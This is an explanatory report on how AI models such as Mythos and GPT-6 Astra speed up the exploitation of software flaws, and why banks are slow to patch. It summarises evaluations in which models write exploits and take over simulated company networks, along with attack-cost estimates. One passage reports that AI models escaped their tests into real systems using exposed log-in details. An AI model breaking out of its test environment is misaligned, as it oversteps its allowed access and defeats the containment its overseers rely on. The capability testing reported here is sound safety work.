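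*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) concludes from a mean of −7 days that exploitation "is routinely occurring before a patch is even released". A mean cannot show this by itself. If attackers first used one flaw 60 days before its patch and three others 5, 10 and 17 days after theirs, the mean would still be −7 days. One long-hidden zero-day can greatly lower the mean without changing how much time a bank has after a normal patch.

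Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) at Google counted 100 zero-days that attackers used in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, so the number has not risen steadily. Google and Mandiant see only some attacks. Mandiant bases its yearly report on its own investigations of targeted attacks, so it misses victims who called another firm or never noticed the intrusion.

The security company VulnCheck keeps a list of known exploited vulnerabilities. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the median (middle) time from the publication of a CVE to evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Two other results in the report do not show attacks coming sooner. The share of flaws with evidence of exploitation on or before the day of publication fell from 28.93% to 23.43%, and about 200 newly published flaws reached the list within 31 days,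 close to the 196 and 194 reported for 2024 and 2025.

The three results are consistent if the change came after a flaw's first month. Both medians are well over a month, so the median can fall when attackers exploit a two-month-old flaw instead of a four-month-old one. That change would make little difference to a bank that patches within 30 days.

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), the longer version of the same report, breaks down all 495 flaws added to the list in those six months. For 116 of them, evidence of exploitation appeared on or before the day the flaw was published, and for another 75 it appeared within the next 31 days. The other 304, about 61%, had been public for more than a month, including 55 that were over four years old.

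VulnCheck's method can make the time between a flaw's publication and an attack look too long or too short. The code in VulnCheck's *Exploitation Timelines* subtracts the CVE's publication date from the date on which the company added the flaw to its list. If an attack on day 3 comes to light on day 50, the interval is 50 days. The real attacks therefore come earlier than the medians suggest, and part of the fall to 80 days could reflect faster reporting. The interval can also be too short, because a CVE can appear after the maker has warned its customers. Garrity said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) that some flaws in the earliest group were public before they had a CVE, so not all of them were zero-days.

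Verizon's yearly data breach report is often cited alongside these two, but its headline figure is a share of breaches, not a length of time. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31% of breaches began with a software flaw, putting flaws ahead of stolen credentials for the first time in 19 years. It also says that AI has cut the time to exploit known flaws "from months to mere hours", but gives no measured interval. The incidents date from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), so they cannot show what happened after Mythos.

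| Series | What it measures | Before Mythos | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Mandiant | Mean days from patch to exploitation | 63 (2018), 5 (2023), −1 (2024), −7 (2025) | 141 flaws disclosed and exploited in January–August, against 127 in all of 2025 |
| VulnCheck | Median days from CVE publication to evidence of exploitation | 120 (2025) | 80 (first half) |
| VulnCheck | Share with evidence on or before CVE publication | 23.6% (2024), 28.9% (2025) | 23.4% (first half) |
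| Verizon | Share of breaches that begin with a software flaw | 31% (year to October 2025) | Not yet covered |

The table's 2026 Google count, which comes from Greig, works out at about 18 flaws a month, up two-thirds from 11 a month in 2025. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) puts the growth at almost 100%, presumably from a different base. Google's count is much lower than VulnCheck's because it includes only flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in the period, while VulnCheck also includes old flaws with new evidence of exploitation.

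### Planning for hours

CERT-In, the Indian cyber agency, advised organisations to plan for much less time than these medians. In its April advisory, it told them to fix critical flaws within 24 hours, because attackers with AI can exploit a flaw hours after its discovery, according to Zee Business. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a month later, CERT-In published a blueprint with a limit of 12 hours, where "feasible", for critical flaws in internet-facing systems.

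A repair limit of hours can make sense even when the median is 80 days, because a bank does not know on the day of disclosure whether attackers will use a flaw that night or next year. The fast cases do the most harm to a bank that plans for the average. If an exploit exists from day 0.5, a repair on day 1 leaves the bank exposed for half a day, compared with 29.5 days for a repair on day 30.

But a bank cannot treat every flaw this way. Garrity found that the number of newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 was only 1.4% of the number of CVEs published, so a bank that rushed every repair would spend most of its effort on flaws nobody was attacking. Banco de España warned that rushed patches can also break things. According to Garrity, a narrower directive from the American cyber agency CISA asks for repair within as little as three days when there are warning signs, such as evidence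 of attacks or a flaw that attackers can exploit automatically. Even a 12-hour limit is too late for flaws that attackers use before disclosure. For the most urgent published flaws, a bank may have to block access to the weak part first, then test and install the patch.

### How much of the shortening comes from AI

Most of the measured shortening happened before Mythos existed. Google's mean fell by 70 days between 2018 and 2025, and 58 days of that drop came by 2023. Other data show attackers speeding up before April 2026. The security company Rapid7 (2026) counted 146 serious new flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 the year before.

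Earlier AI models could have contributed to the most recent drop in the time between flaw and attack, but the investigators doubt that they did much. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) describes attackers using AI for research, deception and writing malware, but still attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 to basic human and systemic failures. According to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026), Verizon's researchers blame slow patching more than AI for the growing share of breaches that begin with a flaw. Their view is more cautious than the phrase "months to mere hours" in Verizon's announcement. TechTarget reports that a study by Verizon's researchers and Anthropic found that fewer than 2.5% of attackers' AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques. Attackers mostly used AI to do familiar things faster and more often.

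Criminals can also save time by organising themselves better. Some groups specialise in getting into a network and then pass the access to another group, which steals data or locks the systems for ransom. Mandiant found that the median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. It attributes the drop to closer cooperation, with the first group now often installing the second group's tools during the break-in.

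The evidence for 2026 is mixed. Garrity confirmed attacks on 14 of 1,061 flaws found with the help of AI, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all flaws. The 14 include only one of the 126 published CVEs that he traced to Anthropic's findings. He concludes that the danger has been overhyped relative to the evidence so far. However, his count covers only flaws found with AI, and attackers can also use AI to write exploits for flaws that people found without it. His data also end in June, and evidence of attacks often appears months later.

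The clearest cases of AI speeding up attacks are the August attack on the print-management program and the patch-analysis tool that Google found in November, both after that date. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded in September that AI was "measurably changing" the pace of both discovery and exploitation. So AI probably shortened the time between the publication of some flaws and attacks on them in the second half of 2026. Nobody can say by how many days on average, partly because attackers do not report which tools they used.

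Many attackers don't need a new software flaw, or any flaw at all. In Mandiant's investigations for 2025, attackers got in by exploiting a flaw in 32% of intrusions. Voice phishing, in which a caller tricks an employee into giving access, accounted for 11%, access left over from an earlier break-in for 10%, and email phishing for 6%. Verizon puts the abuse of stolen credentials at 13%, according to Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026).

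Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) found that weaknesses in passwords, log-ins and access rights played a material part in almost 90% of the firm's investigations, a much higher figure than Mandiant's or Verizon's. The figures are compatible because Mandiant and Verizon count only how the intruder first got in. An intruder who enters through a flaw may still need a stolen password to reach customer accounts.

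If banks resemble the other organisations in these data, installing every patch on the day of its release would have closed the entry point used in at most about a third of the intrusions. The real share would be smaller, because some of the attackers in that third used flaws that had no patch yet.

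## What tests show about Mythos's speed and accuracy

An AI model widens a bank's exposure window only if it can quickly turn flaws into working exploits, and it helps the bank's own staff only if most of the flaws it reports are real. Anthropic published the first evidence on both points in its technical report of 7 April, and British government testers published theirs six days later.

### How Anthropic tested the model

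Carlini and colleagues placed each program and its source code in a container, a sealed-off part of a computer with no internet connection. They gave Mythos a paragraph of instructions that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." The model read the code, looked for places where it might fail and ran the program to check. It then either said it had found nothing or wrote a report with a demonstration exploit. The team ran many copies at once and gave each a different file, starting with the files most likely to contain flaws. A final copy read each report and filtered out flaws that were real but trivial.

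A person chose the program and the model did the rest, but a search could take many runs. In OpenBSD, an operating system that firewalls often use, Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash the machine remotely. The run that found it cost less than $50, but the team could not have known in advance which run would succeed. It made a thousand runs for a total of just under $20,000, and the others produced several dozen lesser findings.

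A 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, resembles the invented flaw in the bank's website. The part of FreeBSD that shares files over a network accepted up to 400 bytes of data where it had room for 96, so any excess spilled into nearby memory. After several hours of scanning, Mythos had found the flaw and written an exploit that gives an attacker anywhere on the internet complete control of the server. The attack code was too long for the available space, so Mythos split it across six requests.

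The best evidence on speed comes from a test on flaws that already had patches. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos a list of 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The model picked 40 that looked usable and wrote working exploits for more than half. One of the harder exploits, which combined several flaws, took less than a day and cost less than $2,000. A skilled researcher has historically needed days or weeks for each flaw.

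These patches were more than a year old, so Mythos may have learned about some of the flaws in training. In a few cases it referred to published instructions for exploiting them. Carlini and colleagues doubt that memory explains the results, because the model wrote equally sophisticated exploits for previously unknown flaws.

Mythos improved on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous model, much more at writing exploits than at finding flaws. In several hundred attempts on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits. Mythos produced 181 in a repeat of the test. The test was easier than a real attack because it left out the browser's sandbox, which separates a web page's code from the rest of the computer. In a separate test on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos caused 595 of the milder kinds of crash, a little over twice as many as Opus 4.6. Mythos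 also took full control of ten programs, while Opus 4.6 did not take full control of any.

Mythos scanned the Linux kernel several thousand times and found flaws that an attacker could reach from outside, but it did not manage to exploit any of them because the kernel has several layers of defence. Its successful Linux exploits all started from an ordinary user account on the machine, so an attacker would first need another way in, such as a stolen password.

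### False alarms and missed flaws

A tool that searches for flaws can raise a *false alarm*, by reporting a flaw that isn't there, or it can miss a real flaw. Suppose a bank's payment program has 50 serious flaws, and a model sends 100 reports, of which 40 are correct. Then 60% of the reports are false alarms, and the model has missed 20% of the flaws.

False alarms take up a bank's staff time because someone has to check every report. If an analyst needs half a day per report, the 60 false alarms take up 30 working days, and the 40 real flaws wait longer for repair. A missed flaw takes up no staff time, but an attacker may find it later. A tool that reports only obvious flaws will raise few false alarms but miss many other flaws.

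Anthropic's evidence on false alarms is strong for memory errors, such as the one in FreeBSD. A program called AddressSanitizer detects when software accesses memory it shouldn't, so a computer can confirm the report without human help. Using this check, Carlini and colleagues had found no false alarms in FFmpeg.

The evidence is weaker for logic flaws, where the program runs normally but allows something it should forbid, such as logging in without a password or a bank clerk approving her own payment. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that they have no comparable automatic check for these flaws.

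Anthropic also hired security contractors to check reports by hand. The contractors agreed exactly with the model about how severe the flaw was in 89% of 198 reports, and were within one level in 98%. These figures measure agreement on severity, and Carlini and colleagues do not give the share of reported flaws that turned out to be real. The contractors also saw only reports that had passed the model's own filter.

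In April, outsiders could check very few of Anthropic's thousands of other findings, because software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of them and Anthropic would not describe the rest. For some of the unpublished flaws, Anthropic released cryptographic fingerprints of its reports. Once it publishes the reports, readers can use the fingerprints to confirm that it had them in April. Until then, readers cannot tell from the fingerprints whether the flaws are real.

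Epoch AI describes a harder test on the data-transfer tool cURL, whose maintainers had already scanned the code with several AI tools. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. That is a false-alarm rate of 80%, but it is based on only five reports, and even an accurate tool will have a high rate on a program with almost no flaws left to find. The maintainers thought there were few false alarms, and the internet company Cloudflare thought the same about its own trial. But cURL's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos found more than earlier tools had.

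Epoch AI concludes that Mythos was a large advance in writing exploits, but that its advance in finding flaws is unclear. Anthropic's partners reported a large number of new flaws in the spring, but they were also spending far more on searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. Epoch AI thinks Mythos searches better mostly because it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better. Its skill at writing exploits helps, because a working exploit proves that the flaw is real.

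Nobody can calculate how many flaws Mythos misses in a real program, because the total number is unknown. Testers can instead plant flaws in a program and count how many Mythos misses.

### The AI Security Institute's tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government, has tested the cyber skills of AI models since 2023. In some of its tests, called "capture-the-flag" tasks, a model must find and exploit a planted flaw to retrieve hidden text. Aldasoro and colleagues report that on a suite of 95 such tasks, Mythos succeeded in 68.6% of its attempts at the expert-level tasks, more than any earlier model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released a few weeks later, succeeded in 71.4%.

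AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the first independent test of the model, reports a score of 73% on expert-level tasks. The lower figure seems to come from AISI's later comparison with GPT-5.5. Neither difference is large enough to show which model is better, since AISI has few expert-level tasks, only eight of the 70 in one version of the suite.

A model can fail one of these tasks because it missed the flaw or because it found the flaw but couldn't exploit it. The scores therefore give only a rough idea of how often a model misses flaws. They don't measure false alarms, because every task contains a flaw and the model starts with that information.

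AISI also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking over all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time.

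GPT-5.5 later matched this with three takeovers in ten, but AISI had tested an early version of Mythos. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version succeeded in six attempts out of ten. The newer version also solved a second network, Cooling Tower, in three attempts out of ten, where the early version had failed every time. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's partners received the newer version. Some early claims that GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos therefore compared it with a weaker model than the one in use.

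Both networks were easier to attack than a bank's would be. They had no security staff and no software to detect or block intruders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The model also started inside each network, so it never had to break in. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it access, but that the test could not show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

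AISI measures a task's difficulty by estimating how long a human would need to complete it, so the 20 hours do not describe the model's speed. By this measure, the length of cyber task that leading models could complete in four attempts out of five had been doubling every 4.7 months before Mythos appeared. Mythos then solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt. Each would take an expert at least eight hours, but they were too easy for Mythos to show how much better it was.

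### What an attack costs

Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that one full attack would cost $5,000–$10,000 with Mythos, about a fifth of that with other leading models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and as little as $50–$100 with cheap models such as DeepSeek. They assume that an attack uses about 100 million tokens and that the attacker pays current cloud prices. The Mythos estimate is a range because tokens the model writes cost more than tokens it reads, and the mix can vary.

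The 100 million tokens match the limit that AISI set for each attempt, and many attempts failed. If every attempt used its full allowance, a successful attack with Mythos would cost about $8,000–$17,000 if six in ten attempts succeeded, or $17,000–$33,000 if three in ten did. These figures exclude the cost of first getting into the network.

AISI's own cost figures are much lower than the estimates from the Bank for International Settlements, which may be more than ten times too high. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an attempt of 100 million tokens cost about $85 on Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI's figures are probably lower because an agent resends much of the same text to the model at each step, and AI companies charge far less for repeated text.

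A cheap attempt may still achieve little. On The Last Ones, DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and wasn't among the best models even then. An attacker with a small budget can make many attempts with such a model, but more attempts won't help if it always gets stuck at the same step.

### What remains of the Spanish doubt

AISI had published results on 13 and 30 April, so Banco de España was out of date when it wrote in May that all the information about Mythos came from Anthropic. AISI doesn't sell the model, so its results also remove much of the concern that Anthropic was exaggerating for commercial reasons. The results confirm that Mythos can exploit flaws and link many steps into a complete attack without human help.

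Banco de España was still right that nobody had fully validated the model. AISI did not check the thousands of flaws that Anthropic said it had found, or measure how many of the model's reports were false alarms. None of these tests used a real bank's systems. A large bank has staff who watch its network and controls that limit what one stolen account can do, and AISI's networks lacked much of this. The model's chance of success against a bank could therefore be far below six in ten, but nobody can estimate it from the published tests. Banco de España has proposed that hired teams use such models to attack banks' live systems, which would produce the missing evidence if the banks published the results.

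### Later models

Anthropic's next versions were only somewhat better than Mythos at cyber tasks. According to Epoch AI, Mythos completed 29.2% of its runs on CyScenarioBench, a test of long, multi-stage attacks by the security company Irregular, and Claude Mythos 5, released in June, completed 36.7%. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Claude Mythos 5 across the company's internal tests.

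OpenAI's models improved more. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded in 59% of its CyScenarioBench runs, about twice Mythos's rate. Irregular worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, which made it less independent than AISI's.

Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra on real, current software and devices with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group. During the tests, Astra found several zero-days. One, in a widely used open-source database system, lets an attacker on the same network run commands on the server. This finding is closer to a bank's concerns than most test results because many companies keep customer records in databases.

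In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra was much better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting flaws, but scored about the same on tasks that involve evading detection (52% against 51%). The risk to a bank that is good at spotting intruders may therefore have grown less than the other scores suggest.

On 1 December, AISI published results from a harder network, Zero Energy. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the network's designers worked through the likely threats, reviewed its security and planted no route for an attacker to find. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), also from AISI, reports that both models solved the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

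| Model | Simulated network | Full takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos, early version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Mythos, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). That time measures the model's own speed, unlike AISI's estimates of human working time. Thesis9 adds that a setup error gave the model a head start and that, as before, no security team was watching. AISI had also switched off the safeguards meant to stop the public version from helping with attacks.

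Zero Energy is evidence against one objection to the spring tests, that the models only found routes somebody had left for them. AISI tested only OpenAI's models and plans to test other companies' later, so the results don't show how Claude Mythos 5.2 or Google's Gemini 4 would do. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded the same week with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), addressed to all organisations.

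AISI found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap also held for Mythos, an open-weight model of similar ability would have arrived between August and November. AISI warns against this kind of projection because Mythos and GPT-5.5 were unusually large jumps that open-weight developers might take longer to match. The timing matters because developers cannot withdraw an open-weight model after releasing it, and users can remove its safeguards.

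### Attacks on real systems

Attackers were slower to use these abilities than the test results might suggest. In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but that attacks had not yet risen comparably. In early November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that officials still saw no matching rise in exploitation.

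Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers combined tools made for security testing with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to other models. The NCSC added that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, as in the August attack on the print-management program.

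During security evaluations over the summer, AI models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also got out of their tests and into real systems, without any attacker directing them. In most cases they used basic means, such as exposed log-in details. These incidents show that a model can get into a real system, but not that it can get into a well-defended one.

There is less evidence of attacks that used a flaw found by AI. Google may have caught the zero-day exploit it attributes to AI before the attacker could use it widely. Attackers have used the 14 AI-found flaws in Garrity's count, but anyone can read about a flaw once it has a CVE. The count therefore doesn't show that any attacker had a model like Mythos.

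## Why banks repair software slowly

The bank in the earlier example needed 30 days to install a patch a few lines long. Copying the new file to a server takes minutes. The bank spent nearly all of that time finding out which machines needed the patch, making sure it broke nothing else, and waiting for a time when few customers were online.

### One patch through a large bank

The server program runs on 40 of the bank's machines, and its maker publishes the patch on Friday 20 March. The 30 days could go like this:

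| Step | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Find the affected machines | 20–24 March | 4 |
| Rank the urgency | 24–25 March | 1 |
| Test on a copy of the website | 25 March–7 April | 13 |
| Approve the change | 7–9 April | 2 |
| Wait for a maintenance slot | 9–11 April | 2 |
| Install on four machines and watch them | 11–18 April | 7 |
| Install on the other 36 and check | 18–19 April | 1 |

A network scan finds the five machines missing from the bank's inventory, including a test server that a project team set up years ago and forgot. The bank also has to find out who maintains each machine, because the security staff who read the maker's notice usually aren't allowed to change the website's servers.

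Next, the security staff decide how urgent the patch is. They look at the flaw's severity score, whether an attacker can reach the machine from the internet, whether anyone is already using the flaw, and what the machine does. This flaw scores 9.8 and affects a public website, so it goes to the top of the list. Most flaws are much less urgent. By mid-November 2026, researchers had published 100,000 flaws that year, and attackers were known to have used 1,363 of them, or about 1.4%, according to figures from VulnCheck's Josh Bressers in The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). His colleague Garrity found the same share for the first half of the year.

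Testing takes longest. Staff install the patch on a copy of the website, log in, move money and print statements. They also test the other programs that connect to the server, and find that an old payment program logs in with a 250-character user name built from account numbers. The patched server rejects names over 200 characters, so installing the patch immediately would have stopped those payments. A programmer spends a week changing the payment program, and then staff restart the tests.

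A group of managers, often called a change board, then reviews the patch alongside the bank's other planned changes for that week so that they don't conflict. The person who prepared the change cannot approve it. At the end of a quarter or a year, when the accounts have to be right, many banks allow only emergency changes.

The bank waits for a weekend to install the patch. It first patches four machines and watches them for a week, so that an undiscovered fault would affect only a tenth of the website's machines. The following weekend it patches the other 36 in small groups while the rest serve customers. Staff then scan all 40 to confirm the new version is running. A machine can have the new file on its disk and still be vulnerable, because a program keeps the old code in memory until it is restarted.

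The bank also needs a way to undo the patch if it fails. It keeps a copy of the old version and decides beforehand who can call off the work and by what hour, so that there is time to restore the website before morning. Restoring the old version reopens the flaw, and it may not be possible if the patch changes how the program stores data, because the old version can't read what the new one has saved.

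AI can help with some of these steps. Suppose it lets the bank find the machines in one day instead of four and finish the tests in six days instead of 13. The change board then approves the patch on Monday 30 March, ten days earlier than before. But the next slot is on Saturday 4 April, so after the week of watching, the job ends on 12 April, only seven days sooner.

Large banks also have an emergency process in which a few senior people approve a patch by phone, staff run only the essential tests, and installation starts the same night. The bank in the example could have used it, or blocked long user names at the firewall on the first day and then tested the patch at its usual pace. The emergency process requires people to drop their other work, so a bank can't use it for every patch.

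Good figures on how long banks take to fix software flaws are hard to find. APRA's April findings on slow patching, the RBI's June survey and the ECB's July letter to banks all give no number of days. The nearest measure is Verizon's median of 43 days to fix a critical flaw fully, which covers organisations of all kinds. Banks may be faster because supervisors inspect them, or slower because they have more old systems.

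The number of patches has also grown. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to a count by the security company Qualys reported in The Straits Times. Microsoft combines most of its Windows fixes into a monthly package. A bigger package changes more code at once, and if one fix breaks a payment program, the bank usually can't leave out just that fix.

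### Legacy systems

A *legacy system* is old software or hardware that is still in use and is hard to change, test or replace. In many banks the most important one is the core banking system, which records the balance of every account and updates it with each payment. Programmers wrote many of these cores in the 1970s and 1980s in COBOL, a language from 1959, and banks still run them on large central computers called mainframes. Old cores cause difficulty when a bank has to change something. Age alone doesn't make them unsafe, because IBM still issues security fixes for its mainframes and banks have had decades to correct errors in their cores.

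One reason is that nobody has a complete list of the programs that depend on the core. Over forty years, a bank connects dozens of them to it, for cards, cash machines, tax reports and the mobile app. One may read account numbers from characters 11 to 20 of each line in a nightly file from the core. If a patch adds one character at the start of the line, that program reads the wrong number. If the program's author retired without documenting it, the bank discovers the connection only when the program fails. Because testers can't check connections they don't know about, they have to run the whole end-of-day process several times and see whether anything breaks.

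Few people can repair a core banking system written in COBOL. Universities rarely teach the language, and the programmers who know a particular system best are often close to retirement. A bank with three such programmers can't work on ten urgent fixes at once. AI models can read and write COBOL, which may ease the shortage, but someone still has to check that the changed program calculates interest correctly on, say, a savings product the bank stopped selling decades ago.

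Other systems are hard to patch because the maker has stopped supporting them. Microsoft ended free security updates for the ordinary editions of Windows 10 in October 2025. A bank that still uses it has to pay for extended updates or go without. The bank may have little choice but to keep using Windows 10 if, for example, its cheque scanner works only with that version and the scanner's maker has gone out of business.

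Banks also have fewer quiet weekends for installing patches. Since October 2025, euro-area banks have had to let customers send instant payments that arrive within ten seconds, at any hour. UPI, India's instant payment system, also runs day and night. A bank can keep such a service running by patching one of two identical systems while the other handles payments, but an old core banking system may have no second copy that can take over without an interruption.

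Replacing the core would remove many of these problems, but it is a far bigger change than any patch. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new system over one weekend. Up to 1.9 million customers lost access to their accounts, and TSB did not get back to normal until December. Regulators later fined it £48.65 million.

AI also makes it riskier to leave these systems alone. The Straits Times reported that Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, told a congressional committee in November that the growing speed and ability of computer systems make old equipment age much more quickly. Obscure banking programs used to be partly protected because few attackers would spend weeks studying them. An attacker who can get a copy of such a program can now use a model to do much of that work with little effort.

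### When there is no patch

Suppose the old payment program runs on an operating system whose maker stopped issuing fixes two years ago, and a researcher publishes a new flaw in it. The bank may not be able to remove the flaw until it replaces the system, which could take years. Until then the exposure window stays open, unless the bank can block every route to the flaw.

The bank first isolates the program by putting it on a separate part of the network, behind a firewall that lets in only the two servers that send it payments. An attacker who has taken over an employee's laptop can no longer reach the program. But the payments have to get through, so an attacker who takes over one of the two servers can still use the flaw. Isolation therefore forces attackers to build a longer exploit chain, which Mythos is good at doing.

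The bank can also restrict access, for example by allowing only five people to log in instead of 60 and requiring a code from their phone as well as a password. This makes a stolen password much less useful, but it doesn't protect against a flaw that an attacker can use without logging in, such as the one triggered by an overlong user name.

The last measure is monitoring, in which the bank records every connection to the program and raises an alarm if, for instance, the program starts sending data to an unfamiliar address. By then the attack is under way, so the alarm helps only if someone reacts in time. The person who attacked the print-management program in August broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. To stop an attack that fast, the bank would have to disconnect the program automatically, and every false alarm would stop the bank's payments.

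Supervisors accept these measures as second best. In the ECB's letter *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026) asks the largest euro-area banks to replace or update unsupported systems, or to add "comprehensive protection through additional controls" where replacement isn't feasible. The RBI's rule that banks must track exceptions matters because a temporary measure can easily stay in place for ten years.

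### The danger of patching too fast

An update can shut down a bank's systems even without an attack. On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update to Falcon, its program for detecting intruders on computers. The update made Falcon look for a 21st value in a list of only 20, and reading past the end of the list crashed Windows. Microsoft estimated that this affected about 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

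CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not start properly to receive the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. Banks in Australia, South Africa and elsewhere had trouble with payments or staff log-ins. The RBI counted ten Indian banks and non-bank lenders with minor disruptions.

The update was new information about how to recognise attacks, not a patch for a vulnerability. Security companies send out such information quickly because attackers' methods change all the time. An automatic check missed the mistake, and CrowdStrike then sent the update to all customers at once. Even customers who had chosen to stay on an older, proven version of Falcon received it, because CrowdStrike treated it as data rather than a new version of the program. If those customers had been able to try the update on a few machines first, as the bank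 in the example does with its patch, most of their computers would have kept running.

In its May report, Banco de España expressed doubt about the quality of quick fixes, a concern that applies to both software makers and banks. The software maker may rush out a patch that closes only part of the flaw or damages something else, and the bank may then shorten the tests that would have revealed the problem. AI can speed up both the writing and the testing, but faster tests still won't show that a patch breaks a forgotten program from 1994 if the test environment leaves that program out.

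In November 2026, outages hit American banks, airlines and workplaces within a few days. The Straits Times reported that the causes were still unclear but that security experts and US officials thought hurried patching was probably a major factor. Yuval Itzchakov, the technology chief of a security company, said that emergency patches now go into core systems within hours, often without full testing. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026), also from November, said that banks and the National Security Agency reportedly blamed the outages on rushed fixes for flaws that AI had found. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) also linked some system failures to such patches.

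Brian Moynihan, chief executive of Bank of America, made the most direct statement from a bank. *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026) reports that he blamed recent banking glitches on security patching in real time and assured customers that their money was safe. He is well placed to know the cause, but he also had a reason to prefer this explanation, since diligent security work reflects better on a bank than neglect does.

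The evidence is weaker for the best-known bank outage of that month. On 16 November, a fault at JPMorgan Chase left thousands of people struggling to reach their accounts or send money. *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026) reports that a spokesman told the Associated Press the cause was "a software bug in an on-premise hardware system" and was not cyber-related. He did not mention a patch. A patch could have introduced the bug, but so could any other change, or the bug may have been in the system for years before something triggered it.

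Banks may also take services offline to defend against attackers. In December Standard Chartered suspended online retail banking in Asia and Africa after attempted cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *StanChart’s suspension of online retail banking came after attempted cyberattacks* (2026). The bank called this a precaution against "unusual but limited activity". More than a day later, some markets still had no online service. Customers who can't log in can't tell whether the cause is an attack, a bad patch or the bank's own decision. Because outages have these different causes, counting them doesn't measure how much damage hurried patching does.

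A rough calculation shows when speed is worth the risk. Suppose that skipping the 13 days of tests adds a 2% chance of an outage that would cost the bank €5 million, which is an expected cost of €100,000. If a successful attack would cost €50 million, skipping the tests is worthwhile when the chance of such an attack in those 13 days is above 0.2%. The chance could easily be higher than that for a flaw in a public website that criminals are already exploiting, but it is probably lower for a flaw in an internal program that nobody has attacked anywhere.

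A bank can't rush every patch. On the same numbers, if it skipped the tests for 100 patches a month, it should expect two outages a month, at a cost of €10 million.

HSBC has tried to make room for urgent patches by pausing other work. In early December, its chief information officer said the bank was putting nonmandatory system changes on hold until the end of 2026 and moving all available technology staff to cyber defence, according to EconoTimes' *HSBC Puts Nonmandatory System Changes on Hold for Cybersecurity Push* (2026). Making fewer other changes should free up maintenance slots and reduce conflicts between changes. But customers wait longer for new features, and the bank may also delay replacing old systems if it counts that work as nonmandatory.

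### How supervisors pressed for speed

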